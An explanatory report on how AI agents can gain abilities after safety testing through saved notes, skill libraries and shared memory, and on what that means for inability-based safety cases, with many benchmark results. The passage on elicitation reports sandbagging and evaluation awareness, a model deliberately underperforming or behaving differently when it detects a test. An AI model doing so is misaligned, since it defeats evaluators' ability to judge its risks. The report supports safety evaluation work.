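# AI agents that gain abilities after testing through memory, skill libraries and learning in deployment

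## What does it mean to claim that an AI system cannot do something dangerous?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run code, search the web and work through long tasks with little human help. Before releasing an agent, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If the agent does not show these abilities in testing, its developer may conclude that it cannot do the harm in question and release it partly on that basis. But many agents save notes or reusable code as they work, and some developers keep training the underlying model while people are using it. An agent may therefore become able to do things that it could not do when it was tested, and the test result would then be out of date.

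### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so every user gets the same file. Only the text given to the model changes from one use to the next. This text, called the context, includes the instructions, the exchange so far and the output of any tools. It must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. A session is one continuous run of work with one context. When the session ends, its context is discarded, and the next session keeps nothing from it unless another part of the system has kept a record.

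That other part is usually the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and manages its context. The model and harness together make an agent. If the harness lets the agent write files that a later session can open, the system gains stored state, which is everything outside the weights that carries over to a later session, such as notes, skills (saved procedures), data files and logs.

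A deployed system at time t therefore has three parts:

S(t) = (W(t), H(t), M(t))

W stands for the weights, H for the harness and M for the stored state. Any of them can change while the others stay the same. A developer who retrains the model changes W, and a software update that adds a web browser changes H. An agent that writes down how it got past an obstacle changes M, and no one has to approve or even notice the change. People often speak of "the model" as if W were the whole system, which does little harm when the system is a chatbot with no memory or tools.

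### Inability and the other grounds for calling a system safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft wrote safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument that an AI developer could use in one. In an inability argument, the simplest type, the developer argues that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted system might be dangerous and shows that monitoring, access limits and similar measures prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do serious harm and gives reasons to think it will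 reliably behave as intended. In a deference argument, meant for still more powerful systems, people accept the word of AI advisers they have found credible. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful.

An inability claim is the claim that an AI system cannot do a stated harmful task, even with no safeguards in place. A chatbot that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, so a tester has to remove the refusals before checking whether it can. If the system lacks the ability, it matters little whether a user gets past the filters or a thief copies the weights. But a developer who relies on inability alone has no other protection if the claim turns out to be false.

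### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

The fullest worked example of such an argument concerns hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets it out in Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation from safety engineering. The notation breaks broad claims that nobody could prove directly into claims narrow enough to check. Arguments link a claim to the narrower claims beneath it, and evidence supports the lowest ones.

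The argument relies mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, so that "the system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system scores poorly on this set of vulnerability exercises". Each substitution assumes that the two things are similar enough, and the notation lets the writer record that assumption beside the step as a side-claim.

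The template's top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably tie test results to a probability of harm. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and apply the inability argument only to conventional attacks. Testers cannot write tests for kinds of attack that no one has foreseen, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, with a plan for revising the case or taking the system offline.

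That argument begins with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a technical non-expert tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise this person's ability to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that AI systems and people find the same things hard, which is doubtful for language models.

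Testers cannot test a dangerous AI system on a real power grid, so they need proxy tasks, which they can run safely and whose results stand in for a dangerous ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Software can score these challenges because the player either finds the string or does not. One set covers discovery (finding the file and lines of code that contain the flaw) and another covers exploitation.

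A raw score on these challenges means little without a threshold. To set one, evaluators would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search. If non-experts working with the AI system still score below apprentices working without it, the result supports the claim. The comparison is rough because study volunteers don't have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers, and experts have to estimate the effect of some of these differences.

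The last step is the test itself. People can attempt the tasks with the system's help, or the system can attempt them as an agent, alone or with some human oversight. Goemans and colleagues want agent runs even when the worry is a human attacker, because a skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that does better than a person typing questions into it. The claim at the bottom of the argument is then something like "the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery challenges."

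Alongside the claims, the paper lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. A company that wants to release a product has an incentive to pick tasks its system does badly on. Skills may combine in ways that scores on individual tasks miss. The paper suggests partial remedies for these problems, such as outside review of the tasks and cooperation with national cybersecurity agencies. It leaves other defeaters open, including the commercial pressure not to withdraw a product.

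They also concede that their claims are binary, with each treated as true once the evidence is in. This means a lot of doubt goes unrecorded in a long chain. If six independent steps each have a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only about 74 per cent.

### Elicitation

A system that fails a proxy task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to bring out the best a model can do. In the template, a test result counts towards inability only if the developer also argues that elicitation was good enough.

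How hard testers should work to elicit a model's abilities depends on the attacker they are considering. Light elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For the most capable attackers, testers should match the state of the art: refine the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, wrap the model in agent software and fine-tune it on worked examples. They repeat this on a set of practice tasks until they see no more accidental failures and further effort brings little improvement. They also watch public leaderboards for new techniques used on similar models.

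Some attackers will still do better than the testers. They do not publish their tricks, and a state may own a private collection of vulnerabilities that makes better training material than anything the testers have. To allow for this, Goemans and colleagues propose a conservative threshold, low enough that a system can improve somewhat after release and still fall short of the dangerous level. This margin matters a great deal for agents that accumulate experience, because it lets the template allow for some improvement between testing and use.

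Testers face a different problem if the system underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be capable of it, but that judgement is now out of date. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scores its audits of model behaviour for signs that the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These audits examine conduct, not ability, so the figure does not measure sandbagging, but it makes it harder to assume that a model behaves under test as it would elsewhere. The template's main safeguard is fine-tuning on correct solutions,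 since a model that is hiding an ability should find it hard to resist training that directly rewards using it. This works less well if the worked examples suit the model badly or if the training does not carry over to new tasks.

### A current claim: Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Mythos 5.2 is another current example of an inability claim. Anthropic released it in November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-2. Anthropic set out that threshold in the September system card (the public record of a model's tests) for Mythos 5.1. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Such a model would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a new chemical or biological agent from start to finish without recruiting one of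 the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

The September card describes the evidence for such a judgement. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', which is less reassuring. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. It cited the model's weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

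The results for Mythos 5.2 rose a little. According to passages of its card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these cards, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have reversed it. This falls short of the template, because the company has risk models, proxy tasks and results but no threshold for these exercises that outsiders can check. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

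The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because a model can be below CB-2 and still be dangerous. When Anthropic made the same determination for Mythos 5 in June, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then revised the definition in August. The new version covers only the replacement of scarce experts, and Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it leaves out other ways a model might help.

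### Where developers have stopped relying on inability

Anthropic no longer claims that its models are unable to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether its models cross this threshold, and treats them as if they do. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers a score above 0.80 notable. The case for releasing it therefore rests on control: software that screens requests in real time, restricted access, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection of the weights against theft. The company still claims inability for novel weapons, but restricts access to the riskier biology functions as a precaution.

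In cybersecurity, the domain that Goemans and colleagues chose in 2024, the argument for safety has also shifted from inability to safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, and strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos.

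For the risk that a model might itself act against its developer's wishes, inability is still one of several parts of the safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misbehaviour would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The claim is becoming harder to defend for automated AI research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic argued that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. Mowshowitz rejected the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

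### The object tested and the object used

In all these domains, a developer who claims inability also treats the tested system as a stand-in for the one people will use, but seldom states this assumption separately. The match is imperfect even on the day of release. In the human-run exercises for Mythos 5.1, participants generally worked with an earlier version of the model, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which Anthropic considered representative.

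The deployed system matches the tested one less closely over time. Clymer and colleagues address this with a separate premise in their standard inability argument, which requires that the systems remain incapable of the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period that the safety case covers. The nearest counterpart in the template of Goemans and colleagues is monitoring for new elicitation techniques, which outsiders apply to a model, whereas an agent with stored state can change without any outsider's involvement.

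In the notation above, testers observe that S(0) fails the proxy tasks, and the developer infers that S(t) would also fail them at every later time t in the deployment. The inference holds if the weights and harness stay the same and nothing in M(t) helps with those tasks. It also holds if some part changes, as long as the resulting improvement is smaller than the margin the testers left below the threshold.

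## How do an agent's saved notes change what it can do later?

An agent's stored state includes the notes and records that it can read in later sessions, which developers call persistent memory.

### From a failed task to a useful note

In an invented example, an agent has to match a company's invoices with its bank payments every month, using an old accounting program. In January the agent exports the invoices, finds that the totals don't match and spends hours looking for missing payments. Just before it runs out of time, it notices that the exported file has exactly 5,000 rows. The program cuts off every export at that length without an error message, and no manual mentions this.

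After the harness has recorded the session in a log, the agent distils the log, picking out the few things worth keeping. It writes, "Exports stop at 5,000 rows without warning. Export one week at a time and check the row count," and stores this note in a file named after the accounting program. In February a new session starts with an empty context. The agent finds the file and retrieves the note, which adds its text to the context. It then exports the invoices week by week and finishes the job. If the advice had been wrong, the agent could have used the February log to write a better note.

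The agent's weights did not change between January and February. A tester who set this task in January would have recorded a failure that was out of date by February. The agent could always export one week at a time, but it lacked one fact about the program, which it could learn only by using it. Unless testers let notes carry over between attempts, they measure only how well an agent does when it first uses a system. Notes help much less when an agent cannot carry out the steps at all.

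A saved note can also fail to help. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists four conditions for a stored lesson to help: it must remain in the store, the agent must be able to reach it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the result. A note can be in the store but out of reach if other entries rank above it in every search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a case in which the agent did not check its notes. While working on a website, the agent built its own screenshot tool, which risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. Its notes already named a better tool, which worked in a single run once the agent remembered it.

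### Four ways to keep a record

In the simplest design, the harness adds every message, action and result to the context, so nothing is lost until the context window is full. Long before that, the model has to process the whole history again for every answer, which takes time and money, and it may overlook a detail in the middle.

A second design gives the model tools to create, read, update and delete its own memory files. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose contexts keep growing, compares this approach with others. The result depends heavily on the model's judgement, because the model has to decide what to write down and when to reread it.

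*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically decides what to remember from conversations. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten stored entries closest to it in meaning. The model then adds the fact as a new entry, uses it to update an old one, deletes an entry the fact contradicts, or changes nothing. When a question is asked later, the system retrieves only the most relevant entries.

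A test of Mem0, which stores selected entries from past conversations, used the small model GPT-4o-mini and ten long conversations, with about 200 questions on each. The conversations averaged 26,000 tokens (the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model processes). With the full history in its context, the model answered 72.9 per cent of the questions correctly. With Mem0 it answered 66.9 per cent correctly, but it needed only about 1,800 tokens of stored entries, and its slow responses took around 1.4 seconds instead of 17. These conversations were short enough to fit in the context window, but a record of months of work would not be. The test also measured only whether the system could recall what people had said, not whether memory makes an agent better at its job.

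The fourth design is a playbook of strategies that the system maintains as it works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, a method in which one model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry includes a count of how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful.

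ACE uses ordinary code to merge notes because Zhang and colleagues saw a failure in an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all the notes after every task. They ran it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email and file storage. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without any notes. A test at step 61 would therefore have put the agent's ability almost ten points lower than a test one step earlier. This is a single case, but Zhang and colleagues think any method that relies on complete rewrites runs the same risk.

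ACE itself did much better. Without a playbook, the agent, built on the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 42.4 per cent across AppWorld's completion measures. When it started with an empty playbook and added to it while working through the test tasks, it averaged 56.1 per cent, a gain of about 14 points. When it started with a playbook from earlier training tasks, it averaged 59.5 per cent, a gain of about 17 points. The agent had no answer key while it worked on the test tasks, and learned from signals such as whether its code ran.

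Without reliable feedback, the results were mixed. On a task that involved labelling items in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 per cent when it could see the correct answers, and lowered it to 67.3 per cent when it could not. On a second financial task, it gained 11 points even without the answers. An agent that cannot tell whether it succeeded may save bad advice and then follow it. Zhang and colleagues did not test hacking or laboratory biology, but by this reasoning notes should build up faster in hacking, where an attempted break-in usually works or visibly fails, than in laboratory biology, where a result may take days and have several possible explanations.

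### Notes as files in a commercial service

In April 2026 Anthropic added memory to Claude Managed Agents, its service for companies that build agents on its models. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes the memory as a folder of files that the agent reads and edits with the same command-line tools it uses for other work. This is the scratchpad design on a larger scale. Developers can export the files, see which session wrote each one and restore earlier versions.

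Several agents can also share one store. A company might let all its agents read a central store while each user's agents write to a separate one. If many agents can write to the same store, a fact that one of them discovers can help all the others the next day. The stored information available to any one agent may then grow much faster than it would from that agent's own experience alone.

In an Anthropic product announcement, the online retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors, and the document-processing company Wisedocs reports 30 per cent faster verification. These testimonials don't include the number of tasks or describe the comparison, but they suggest that companies use such memory for repetitive work in one setting, where a note about an earlier mistake is likely to be useful again.

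### What a card game can show

Better models may also benefit more from the same files. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a test with Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through a tower. Persistent file-based memory improved performance three times as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often, though Anthropic did not state how much of that difference came from memory.

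Anthropic published these ratios without the scores or the number of games, and the model's system card lists no Slay the Spire evaluation. The published comparison would hold whether memory had raised Opus 4.8's score from 10 to 11 and Fable 5's from 20 to 23, or Opus 4.8's from 10 to 20 and Fable 5's from 20 to 50. Still, the result suggests that a newer model may gain more than an older one from the same memory tool, so a safety margin based on the older model's gains may be too small.

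A game is also an unusually good place to learn from notes, because its rules stay the same, each run ends with a clear result, and the agent can play as often as its developer will pay for. Cards and enemies vary at random, so the agent cannot replay a winning run, but general advice remains useful. An improvement in a game shows that a model can learn from its own notes under good conditions, but its size does not predict how much notes would help with hacking or weapons research.

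When a study uses few games, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of memory in the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, with ten games in each condition. The agent won three games without stored experience and six with written strategy guides. If the guides made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. By the usual statistical calculation, a study would need more than 40 games per condition to have a good chance of detecting a true rise in the win rate from 30 to 60 per cent. The agent won six games with summaries of earlier games and six without them, so the summaries made no visible difference. People had written the guides in one of the more successful versions, so the result is better evidence that good advice helps than that the agent can produce it.

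Changes to the harness can produce similar improvements. *AlphaDefect* (2026), which presents an expert-level AI player for the sequel, cites a project that used human demonstrations to improve an agent's harness, raising the average floor the agent reached from about 18 to 29. Testers therefore have to keep the rest of the system fixed to show that memory caused a gain.

### Drawing Chinese characters

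An October 2026 experiment came closer to doing this, and its gains from notes were small. Wu and You (2026), in *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, had agents write programs that draw Chinese characters. The 668 items started with simple components and ended with characters of ten or more strokes. The components recur across characters, so lessons about one character should help with others.

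All the agents used Claude Opus 4.7. In the groups with memory, one agent drew and another, the curator, kept the notes. The drawing agent saw a character's name and a reference image, then wrote a program to draw the character and could revise it once. The drawing tasks came in batches of about 50, and the notes changed only between batches. After each batch, Wu graded the drawings without knowing which group they came from, and the curator used the grades to update the notes. A second person graded a sample of 150 drawings and agreed with Wu on success or failure for 92.7 per cent of them.

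The first group had no memory, and the second had free-form notes. The third had notes and a code bank of drawing functions saved from successful attempts. Two more groups also received exact data on how many strokes each character had, where each stroke began and ended, and how the strokes joined. One of these two groups saved its drawing knowledge in a grid notation instead of a code bank.

| Group | Success at first attempt | Failed items retried | Solved on retry | Success including retries |
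|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.8% | none | none | 32.8% |
| Notes | 37.4% | 45 of 418 | 12 | 39.2% |
| Notes and code bank | 35.6% | 56 of 430 | 6 | 36.5% |
| Notes and grid notation, with stroke data | 49.7% | 87 of 336 | 33 | 54.6% |
| Notes and code bank, with stroke data | 53.7% | 107 of 309 | 27 | 57.8% |

Notes raised first-attempt success by 4.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The code bank group's gain of 2.8 points could well be due to chance (p = 0.129). The advantage from notes did not grow steadily as they accumulated. The notes grew from about 1,000 lines after 150 items to more than 5,000 at the end, but over the last six batches the group with notes succeeded on 16.7 per cent of items, against 15.0 per cent for the group without memory. The code bank group reached 22.0 per cent in those batches. Saved code may help more with complicated characters,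 but Wu and You found this pattern only after seeing the results. The hardest items also came last, so they could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of longer experience.

Retries added little. The curators chose which failures to retry, and in the notes group they picked only about one in nine. The agent solved 27 per cent of those, compared with 11 per cent of retried tasks in the code bank group, but there were too few retries to show that notes are better for retrying. The group without memory had no curator and therefore no second attempts, so first-attempt success is the fairer comparison.

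The stroke data made a much larger difference than the notes. Over the last 250 items, the code bank group succeeded on 47.2 per cent with the data and 22.8 per cent without it. The agent could use precise information about a character when given it, but the notes it wrote over hundreds of graded attempts were not as useful. This may be partly because the data described the exact character the agent was about to draw, which practice on other characters would not fully reveal. In the invoice example, by contrast, the agent needed only one fact, which was still true the following month.

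## What does an agent gain by building its own skill library?

An agent that reads a note still has to work out how to act on it, and a saved procedure can spare it some of that work. The code bank in the Chinese-character experiment was a small example. A skill library is a collection of such procedures, stored as code or written instructions, that an agent can look up and use. In coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, a skill is usually a folder with a short description, a page of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the descriptions and opens the folder that seems to fit its task.

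### How Voyager built its library

The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The game has no set goal, so players explore a large landscape, gather materials and make better tools, each of which depends on earlier ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, connected the game to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed.

In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes a task slightly beyond what the agent has done, based on its inventory, its surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed. It then writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it in the game. If the program fails, the harness returns the error messages and the game's feedback, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the code. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete and suggests a correction if it isn't. After four unsuccessful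 rounds, the agent moves on to another task and may return to the failed one later.

When the checker approves a program, a cheaper model writes a description of it, and the harness stores the program under an embedding of that description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each new task, the harness retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match the agent's plan and situation, and adds their code to GPT-4's context. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making a tool can reuse saved programs for gathering the materials.

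### What the library added in Minecraft

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier agent. Without the library, it found few new items in the later stages. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs both with and without the library, but took an average of 21 rounds to reach iron tools with it and 29 without. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without, which is too little evidence to conclude that the library made diamond tools possible.

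Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen before, such as making a compass and collecting a bucket of lava. Voyager had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds per attempt. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and 11 without it, so the library's main benefit was speed. Successful attempts averaged 18 to 21 rounds with the library, depending on the task, and 26 to 36 without it.

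An agent's speed affects its test results because every test has a time limit. If the limit had been 25 rounds instead of 50, the average successful run with the library would still have finished in time on all four tasks, but the average successful run without it would have finished on none. A tester might then have concluded that the agent couldn't do the tasks without the library, when it only needed more time.

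### The same pattern in robots

Experiments with recent models gave a similar result. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models write code to control a simulated robot arm. The ten tasks included putting cans in a basket and closing a microwave door. After a successful attempt, the model reviewed its records and saved a skill with written advice, working code and examples of what had gone wrong. Xie and colleagues then tested the models on the same tasks with different starting arrangements, with 40 attempts in each condition. An agent could restart the task any number of times within four hours.

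| Model | Solved in 30 minutes, no skills | Solved in 30 minutes, with skills | Solved in four hours, no skills | Solved in four hours, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 77.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 5 could do every task without skills if it had four hours. Within 30 minutes, it succeeded on fewer than one in five attempts without skills and more than four in five with its saved skills. Testing with a generous time limit therefore gives some idea of what an agent might later do quickly with a skill library. But it can miss some gains, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on six more attempts with skills than without them even after four hours.

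The skills also made the agents more reliable. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first try in 72.5 per cent of cases without skills and 97.5 per cent with them. First-try success matters for dangerous tasks where a failed attempt would alert the defender or use up scarce materials.

Saved code mattered most for Sol. With one skill for the task it was attempting, Sol succeeded on the first try 67.5 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues removed the code from that skill and left only the advice, the figure fell to 15 per cent, lower than the 27.5 per cent Sol managed with no skill. For the other three models, removing the code changed first-try success by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

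### Giving one agent's skills to another

Wang and colleagues also found that Voyager's library helped AutoGPT, an open-source agent that they ran with the same GPT-4 model. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts at the new Minecraft tasks with the library and in none of 12 without it. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 without its library, so most of the difference between the two agents came from the rest of Voyager's loop. Removing the checker, for example, cut the number of items Voyager found by 73 per cent.

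The robot experiments provide stronger evidence. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 48 per cent of the simulated tasks by itself within four hours. With a skill written by one of the other four models, it solved between 80 and 94 per cent. One in five of these attempts used the starting arrangement on which the skill was built, which may have slightly inflated the result. Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra's skills to GPT-5.6 Sol on a real robot arm. Sol then succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, up from 4 of 30, and completed three tasks that it had failed every time without the skills.

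Other studies found that skills carry over between models, though the size of the benefit varies widely. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), borrowed skills raised scores in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the scores of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. A gain that large probably depends on how closely the skills match the test tasks.

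The model that writes a skill may not be the one that benefits most. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills written by a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, slightly lowered its own score on a set of office questions, from 30.2 to 28.5 per cent, but raised the score of a larger model, Qwen-3.6-27B, from 42.1 to 52.9 per cent. When several agents share a skill library, a developer who tests only the agent that built it could therefore miss gains in another agent that uses it.

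### Practice and new tasks

For an inability claim, it matters whether skills help with tasks the agent has not practised. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that rewrites its own skill folders. The system chooses a skill, attempts a question and compares its answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and edits that skill's files. If a skill keeps failing, the system writes a new one. It automatically tests each change and restores the old version if the test fails.

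Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash and two question sets. GAIA has varied practical questions that often require web searches and other tools. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard academic questions grouped by subject. They had the system practise on one part of each set and tested it on another. The comparison system could also retrieve skills and collect feedback, but it could not rewrite or create skills.

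On Humanity's Last Exam, the full system answered 38.7 per cent of 342 new questions correctly, while the comparison system answered 17.9 per cent. The full system often reused a skill from one biology question on another. On GAIA it scored 66.0 per cent and the comparison system 52.3 per cent, a difference of about nine questions in a test of 65. Most of the skills it had refined on GAIA were never used in the test, because no test question was similar enough. Its success rate on the GAIA practice questions had risen from 65.1 to 91.6 per cent over repeated attempts, so much of the improvement during practice did not carry over to the test.

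Some of the benefit of a self-made skill may come from writing instructions down rather than from practice. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tasks that an agent usually fails without special instructions, such as filling in court forms. A model wrote a skill after seeing one version of a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used that skill on several versions. Sonnet 4.6 solved 10.2 per cent without skills, 30.4 per cent with skills that models wrote in a single pass before any attempt, and 31.1 per cent with skills that models revised after trying the task. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the instructions down. With human-written skills it solved 74.5 per cent, so the models' own skills left out much of what the agent needed.

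More rounds of revision helped only when the model received new information. Zhong and colleagues ran four rounds on one group of office tasks. When the model reviewed only its own work, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. When a "teacher" that could see the human-written skill gave it hints, accuracy rose through all four rounds. ACE, the playbook method, also worked best with reliable feedback. In one category, which included sorting messy files, accuracy was 16.7 per cent without skills and 4.2 per cent with self-revised skills. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a rigid procedure can mislead an agent when the task doesn't match it.

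### Skills compared with plain records

An agent that writes skills usually keeps other things too, such as its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, so any improvement may come from these records rather than the skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the skills and the records. It arranged 500 tasks in five sequences of 100, covering law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, with easier tasks first. The agent received feedback after each task and could then add or edit skills.

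In 13 of 15 combinations of model and subject, agents scored higher on average when they worked through a sequence this way than when they treated each task separately. Guan and colleagues then ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 on three of the subjects with the same history and feedback, but without letting them write skills. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.469 with no history, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. Emptying the skill library but keeping the history would therefore have removed almost none of the gain.

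The average combines tasks with different results. Skills tended to help when the answer had to match exactly, while history alone usually did better on open-ended answers graded against a list of criteria. This suggests that skills are most useful for tasks with a fixed procedure or format.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter controls. Its 180 tasks fall into 30 families, each built around one procedure, such as resolving conflicts between software packages. An agent practises on three tasks from each family, and a separate model call turns the records and feedback from this practice into skills. Lei and colleagues then freeze the library and test the agent on three harder tasks from the same family. One places the procedure inside a broader request, another includes a tempting shortcut that gives a wrong result, and the third requires combining several skills.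 For comparison, they also test agents with no stored experience and agents that can read condensed records of their practice attempts.

The averages below cover ten models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| What the agent could read | All new tasks solved | Tasks that combine skills solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from practice | 34.7% | 22.0% |
| Condensed records of practice | 37.6% | 25.7% |
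| Own skills, revised only after failures | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Own skills, revised after every practice task | 35.1% | 23.7% |

Even the best condition added only about three points. When agents repeated the practice tasks, their average success rate was 44.1 per cent with skills that they had revised after failures, compared with 40.1 per cent without skills. But the same skills lowered the success rate on new tasks for eight of the ten models. Lei and colleagues think that condensing an attempt into a skill discards details that matter later.

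In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where skills did much better than records. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 62.7 per cent of their 166 workplace tasks without stored experience, 71.1 per cent with its own skills, and 51.0 per cent with its entire earlier history in the context. Records may have helped in SkillEvolBench but done harm in *SkillFlow* because the SkillEvolBench agents read short summaries of related attempts. Opus 4.6 gained the most from skills of the 11 models, and the largest loss was 6.0 points, for GPT-5.3-Codex.

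### Combining skills

Wang and colleagues hoped that Voyager's abilities would compound as it used saved programs to build harder ones. Compounding would be a serious problem for inability claims because, as Goemans and colleagues warned, tests of separate skills can miss what an agent can do by combining them. An agent might learn on separate jobs to find a flaw, exploit one and hide its tracks, then use all three skills together.

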